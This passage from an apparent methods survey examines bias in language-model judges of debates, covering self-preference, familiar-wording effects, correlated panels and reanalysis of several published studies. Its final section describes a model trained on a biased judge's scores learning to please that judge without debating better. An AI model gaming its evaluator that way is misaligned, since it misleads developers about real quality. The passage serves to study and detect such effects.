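Counting how often the model's verdict matches its opinion isn't enough, because the model may agree with the side that usually has the better arguments, so the fourth step is necessary. Suppose each group has 100 debates, and the model matches the human verdict in 85 of the first group and 65 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 75%, but it chose the side it agrees with in 120 of the 200 debates, when that side won only 100. The lean is (85 − 65) / 2, or 10 percentage points.

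A smaller bias takes more debates to detect. If the model's true accuracy were 80% in one group and 70% in the other, the test would need about 290 debates in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Debates on the same motion with different winners are especially useful, because the model's opinion stays the same while the quality of the debating changes.

The test also depends on the human judges putting their own opinions aside. If voters favour the side they agree with, and the model shares their views, the model will look fairer than it is. Panel verdicts are less prone to this problem than website votes, but there are far fewer of them.

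British Parliamentary rankings allow another check, which doesn't require asking for the model's opinion. Random rankings would put two teams from the same side first and second in a third of debates. If a model does this much more often than the panels did in the same debates, it is probably judging the motion rather than the teams.

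## Judging debates in which models wrote the speeches

Language models both write and judge debate speeches. Researchers often rank debating programs by having a model judge their debates, and some train new debaters on a model's scores. A model judge may therefore have to choose between a person's speech and a model's, or between speeches by two models, one of them closely related to the judge. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by models like it.

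A judge that usually picks a model's speech over a person's doesn't necessarily have this bias. Any of these could explain its choices:

- **Better text.** The model's speech was better, and a fair adjudicator would have picked it too.
- **Familiar wording.** The judge favours text that resembles what it would have written itself, whoever the author is. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each next word of a text easy to predict.
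- **Own family.** The judge favours text by itself or a related model over equally familiar text by anyone else.

Prompts normally don't name the models that wrote the speeches, so a judge could favour its own model family only by recognising the wording. This makes it hard to tell whether a judge prefers its own family or just familiar wording.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table gives the result to expect from each test if only one explanation were true.

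| Test | Better text | Familiar wording | Own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators judge the same debates | They also prefer the model's speeches | They have no such preference | They have no such preference |
| Judges from other families judge them | They also prefer the model's speeches | They do too, if the wording is familiar to them | They have no such preference |
| An unrelated model rewrites both sides in one style | The preference stays | The preference shrinks | The preference shrinks if the judge relied on wording to recognise its family |

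No single test shows why model judges prefer a model's speeches. If judges from several companies all prefer them, the speeches may be better, or the judges may have similar preferences because they were trained on similar text. Human verdicts on the same debates help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can also use human verdicts to measure each judge's bias. Suppose models A and B come from different families and debate each other many times. A judge from A's family gives A 62% of the debates, a judge from B's family gives A 50%, and human adjudicators give A 54%. Relative to the adjudicators, A's judge favours its own family by eight percentage points and B's judge by four. Without the adjudicators, a researcher would know only that the two judges differ by 12 points. If a judge agrees with the adjudicators on 80% of debates, a researcher needs about 250 debates for an 80% chance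 of detecting an eight-point bias.

In the rewriting test, as with padded speeches, a person should check that the arguments are still the same. The adjudicators should also judge the rewritten debates, because clearer wording may change the verdict a debate deserves.

### Measurements on short answers

Most measurements of self-preference use short answers to users' questions. They differ mainly in what they take to be the fair verdict.

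Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Each judge compared pairs in which it had written one of the answers. Their measure is

Bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people preferred the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960), but on only 42.5% of the pairs in which they preferred the other answer (118 of 278). Its bias is the difference between these rates, 0.52, which is the highest of the eight models.

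The figure of 0.52 makes the bias look larger than it was. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), and people picked it in 1,960 (87.6%). A judge that read nothing and picked GPT-4's answer at random 87.6% of the time would have a bias of 0.75 on this measure, although it would favour GPT-4 exactly as often as people did. GPT-4 may well have had some self-preference, but the bias was 0.52 mostly because its answers were usually better.

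Wataoka and colleagues' other finding is more useful for debates. It covers only the six open models, because they couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Most of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most also treated their own answers and other models' answers alike. This supports the explanation that models favour their own answers because the wording is familiar, at least for these fairly weak models of 2023.

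Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of a panel of three other models as a fair baseline, which matched human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. They measured a model's self-preference as the win rate it gave its own answers minus the rate the panel gave them. Larger models generally had less self-preference. It was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, still favoured itself by 4.8 points.

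When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Wording therefore seems to explain more than half of the smaller model's self-preference. Some of the rest could be a preference for the content that the model tends to produce.

The largest recent measurement of self-preference bias covers 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score all the answers, and compared only pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. They measured the bias as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of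 other models' answers.

| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. Each judge therefore has to be checked for bias towards its own answers.

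Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general taste for a style or for length, although Yang and colleagues claim it does. The baseline is the rate at which a judge picks a designated answer from two written by other models, and either answer can be the designated one. This rate mostly measures how often the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still seem to favour itself. The method holds quality roughly constant, as judged by two other models, but it can't separate a preference for familiar wording from a preference for the judge's own model family.

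They also asked the most biased judges to choose between the answers on five dimensions separately and then took the majority choice, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. This may be another reason to judge a debate dimension by dimension.

None of these answers had an opponent. In a debate, a judge can also compare how well the two sides replied to each other, so its preferences in wording might affect its decision less. Nobody seems to have measured this.

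### GPT-4.1's opening speeches

The test closest to debating uses the opening speeches that Sternlicht and colleagues used to compare model judges with crowd workers. They had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches of up to 600 words, two for each topic, and five strong judges scored them alongside the human experts' speeches. All five gave GPT-4.1's speeches the higher average score, and the preference was strong.

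GPT-4.1-mini preferred speeches by GPT-4.1, a closely related model, but so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, which come from other families. Bias toward their own family can't explain the choices of those two judges. Judges of the same kind had also rated speeches by older programs very harshly, so they don't simply favor anything a machine wrote.

Familiar wording is harder to rule out. GPT-4.1's speeches are divided into paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary. The human speeches are transcripts, which look untidy on the page even when the speeches sounded clear. In its written justifications, Llama-3.3-70B most often praised the GPT-4.1 speeches for being coherent and clear. An adjudicator would also value clarity, but paragraph breaks help only readers, and the experts were speaking to listeners.

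The judges preferred GPT-4.1's speeches even though the test's length limit probably put them at a disadvantage. When a speech was longer than 600 words, the researchers deleted sentences from the end until it fitted, which could remove part of the summary.

No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that style and self-preference may have raised the scores, but they still conclude that modern models can outperform humans at writing good speeches. Their evidence shows only that five model judges from 2024 and 2025 preferred the GPT-4.1 speeches. Collecting human ratings would have been fairly cheap. The human speeches already have 15 ratings each, and giving the 152 new speeches the same number would take 2,280 more. The new raters would also have to score some of the old speeches, in case they were stricter or more generous than the first group.

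To separate style from argument, the researchers could have people read GPT-4.1's speeches aloud, then transcribe the recordings with the same software. If the judges' preference shrank, at least some of it was a preference for tidy text.

### A model against experienced debaters

Belluzzo and colleagues had five people judge each of their 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, and 20 experienced debaters. The judges didn't know which side was the model.

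The model won 51.2% of the verdicts. This must be a share of the individual ratings (256 of 500), because 100 debates can't produce that percentage. If the five raters of each debate voted independently, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 56%. If they always agreed, it could be from 41% to 61%. The model was therefore about as good as the debaters it met, and the data can't show which was slightly better.

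The model's average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because each person had only about five debates, or 25 ratings, while the model had 500. A debater who drew a few unlucky motions could have dropped several places.

Human raters generally scored the model higher than the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, so this lead can't be only a quirk of model judges. On most dimensions of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were, the model scored no better or worse than they did. It won only about half the debates, so better presentation didn't lead to many extra wins. A model judge that gives presentation more weight than people do would rank the same model higher.

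This doesn't prove that the judges of GPT-4.1's speeches were wrong. GPT-4.1 is a newer model, and an opening speech is easier to write well than a reply to an opponent. A fairer comparison would have several models judge Belluzzo and colleagues' 100 debates, which already have human verdicts. The judges should include at least one Llama model and several from other families.

The raters also tended to change their own position on the motion towards the side they named the winner, whether that side was the model or a person. The better debaters may have persuaded them, or some raters may have chosen the winner by asking which side they now agreed with. If they did that, a model judge that separates who debated better from which side it agrees with would disagree with them for a good reason.

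### Debatrix and three experienced judges

*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) has both kinds of verdict on the same debates. The paper describes Agent4Debate, a system that splits a debater's work between four copies of a language model. One searches for evidence, one plans the case, one writes the speech, and one reviews it and lists changes to make. The researchers ran 200 debates between ten competitors on 66 Chinese motions. Seven competitors were Agent4Debate running on different models, two were simpler programs, and the last was a group of ten experienced human debaters, who shared one rating.

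Debatrix, running on GPT-4o-mini, judged every debate three times. Three people with three to five years of experience judging Chinese competitive debates also voted on each one. In the 30 debates between Agent4Debate and the human debaters, each side could get up to three points per debate, one for each verdict in its favour and half for a tie:

| Side | Debatrix, sources | Debatrix, language | Debatrix, argument | Debatrix, overall | Human judges |
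|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| Agent4Debate | 2.48 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 1.78 |

Debatrix gave the human debaters 14% of the points, and the judges gave them 41%. With only 30 debates, the judges' preference for Agent4Debate could be chance, but Debatrix's preference is too large to be chance.

The overall ratings differ in the same way. Debatrix ranked the human debaters ninth of ten according to the paper's table (eighth according to its text), and the judges ranked them fourth. The two rankings differ on the order of nine of the 45 pairs of competitors, and five of those nine pairs include the human debaters.

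The researchers blame the format. The human debaters spoke, and a speech-recognition program transcribed their words, leaving some mistakes and verbal tics in the text. People also rarely cite sources aloud, while one of Agent4Debate's four parts only searches for them. Debatrix gave the humans their lowest marks for language, which fits this explanation. The judges gave the most weight to logic and rebuttal, and considered other things only when the two sides were close on those.

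Debatrix doesn't seem to have favored its own model family. It ran on an OpenAI model but ranked the GPT-4o version of Agent4Debate fourth, while the human judges ranked it third. The Gemini and Claude versions came first and second in both rankings. A judge without this bias can still be unfair to human debaters if it favors polished written text.

The problem appears to have been severe. Debatrix agreed with the judges 66% of the time when the researchers left out every debate with a human debater, and 56% of the time when they included those debates. The judges agreed with one another about equally often in both cases (74% and 73%), so they didn't find the debates with people harder to judge.

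For the average to fall by ten points, Debatrix must have done very badly on the debates with people. If 100 of the 200 debates had included a human, it would have agreed with the judges on about 46% of those 100. If only the 30 in the table had, its agreement on them would have been near zero. Agreement that low isn't believable, so either people took part in many more than 30 debates, or the researchers calculated the averages in another way. Both averages count ties as agreement, which raises them.

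### A tournament judged by one of the competitors

Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, ranked nine models by having them debate. Each pair debated each of 25 topics twice, so that each model spoke first once, and a model won a topic only if it won both debates. The judge, GPT-4, was also one of the nine competitors. It judged itself the winner on 167 of the 200 topics it debated against the other eight models, and the loser on one.

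The researchers argue that the judge can't bias the tournament because the design is symmetrical. This is true of a preference for the first speaker or for one side of the topic, but not of self-preference. Let q be how much better model A debates than model B, t the advantage that A gets from its position in the first debate, and s the bonus that the judge gives to A's style. A's lead in the two debates is then

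First debate: q + t + s

Second debate, with the positions swapped: q − t + s

The average is q + s. Swapping cancels t, but s helps A both times.

GPT-4 probably didn't need a bonus to win this tournament. The final ranking was very close to that of Chatbot Arena, which relies on human votes. The reported distance of 0.083 means that the two rankings disagreed about three of the 36 pairs. Llama-3-70B also judged the debates of one weak model, Llama-2-13B, and had GPT-4 beating it by 21 topics to none. With GPT-4 as the judge, the score was 24 to none. The models were so unequal that a small bonus would rarely have changed a result. It would matter much more in a tournament between the best models of 2026.

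The second judge gives a little evidence of a family preference, though the researchers don't discuss it:

| Llama-2-13B against | Topics won and lost, GPT-4 as judge | Topics won and lost, Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0–5 | 8–4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8–0 | 17–0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0–7 | 0–4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0–7 | 0–4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2–13 | 0–6 |

Llama-3-70B judged Llama-2-13B more favorably than GPT-4 did in debates against Mixtral, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and reversed the result against Mixtral. But Llama-2-13B also did better against the other Llama models, where a preference for the Llama family should have helped both sides, and it lost by less to Llama-3-70B itself. Llama-3-70B may simply have rated Llama-2-13B's way of arguing more highly than GPT-4 did.

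The researchers also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. Three student volunteers each read the 50 debates between Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, and agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them, or 81.3% on average. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because if GPT-4 named a winner in every debate, always choosing Llama-2-70B would have matched its verdict in 32 of the 50, or 64%. The test also can't measure self-preference, because neither debater was a GPT model. Having the students judge GPT-4's close matches against Llama-3-70B would have been more informative.

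### When the judges are related

Using a panel can reduce the effect of a single judge's bias. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge.

Model judges are somewhere between these extremes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* compared how six models from three companies scored short debate replies. Scores from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average correlation of 0.844, and scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.772. Models from the same company probably agree this closely in part because they share training data and methods. Putting both Claude models on a panel of three would nearly give one judge two votes.

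Judges from different companies weren't very independent either. On three of the four qualities they scored, correlations between the six judges ranged from about 0.65 to 0.91. Some small Llama judges agreed much less with the six, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.27, but they also agreed little with one another, so they were probably noisier. Adding a weaker judge can make a panel more varied without making it more accurate.

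In one example, the topic was that the Earth is not flat. The user argued that it is a spheroid, and GPT-4.1's job was to argue against the user. Its reply agreed with the user and offered more evidence that the Earth is round. The contest's annotators failed the reply on all four qualities because it argued the wrong side. All six judges passed it on all four, including the Claude and Gemini models, whose verdicts can't be explained by bias towards a model from their own family. The reply was fluent, relevant and true, but the judges seem to have missed that it didn't oppose the user, which a human adjudicator would be unlikely to overlook.

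The judges also ranked the competing systems differently from the annotators. When the judges' scores were averaged, all six systems that the paper's team built on large models beat the organisers' simple baseline, but the annotators placed the baseline above four of the six. The judges and annotators disagreed most about quality, which covers accuracy and support from evidence. The annotators passed all of the baseline's replies on quality, but only 2% to 31% of the replies from each of the six systems.

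The researchers tried to correct for related judges with a statistical model that treats agreement within a family as partly redundant. This helped only a little, raising the rank correlation on quality between each judge's estimated accuracy and the official results from 0.22 to 0.29. Giving related judges less weight can't add information that is missing from all the judgments.

### Ranking and training debaters on model verdicts

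These results matter for any public leaderboard that ranks models by their debates. Suppose a leaderboard uses mirrored debates and has a panel of three models vote on the winner. The panel reduces random errors and, if the judges come from different companies, the effect of judges favoring models from their own family. Neither mirroring nor the panel removes a preference for certain wording that all three judges share, so models that write that way still have an advantage.

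The simplest way for an organiser to reduce the remaining risk is to keep a judge out of any debate in which its own family takes part, though different pairs of models then face different panels. The organiser can also publish each judge's votes and recalculate the ranking without each judge in turn. If a model falls several places when its own family's judge is removed, its rank depended on that judge. A preference that the judges share can be found only by having human adjudicators judge some of the debates, ideally close ones between the top models, because biased judges will still pick the right winner in lopsided debates.

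Ranking people and models together is riskier. Evidence from Agent4Debate suggests that a model judge reading transcripts may rank experienced debaters near the bottom when human judges rank them near the top. A leaderboard that includes both people and models should use a separate ranking by human judges to compare them, or at least have the human debaters write their speeches.

Developers also use model verdicts to improve debaters, so bias in those verdicts can lead them to the wrong design. In the Agent4Debate experiments, removing the part that searches for evidence hurt performance most, as judged by Debatrix. The human judges gave sources less weight and might have found this change less damaging.

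The full ratings suggest that the choice of judge did matter. Debatrix rated the DeepSeek version of Agent4Debate about 50 points above the simpler DeepSeek program, but the human judges rated it only nine points above. For Claude, the gain was 50 points under Debatrix and 40 under the human judges. Both rankings span about 80 points, so these gaps are roughly comparable. A developer who looked only at Debatrix would think that Agent4Debate helped DeepSeek as much as it helped Claude.

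Bias in a judge's scores matters more when the scores are used to train a model than when they are used to rank competitors. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to speeches in a style it favours. If two competitors differ by a whole point, the bonus rarely changes the winner. In training, the judge often compares two drafts of the same speech by the same model, which may differ in quality by only 0.1. The bonus then decides many of the comparisons, and every round of training pushes the model further towards the favoured style. If the judge and the model belong to the same family, training may reward the model for sounding more like itself.

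Training can still work despite this. Wang and colleagues' small models improved by human ratings as well as by InspireScore, but the researchers knew this only because they had people rate debates from before and after training. A developer should do the same, using adjudicators who don't know which debates came from the trained model. If the judge's scores keep rising after the adjudicators' ratings have levelled off, the model is learning to score well with that judge, and further training on those scores will do little to improve its debating.
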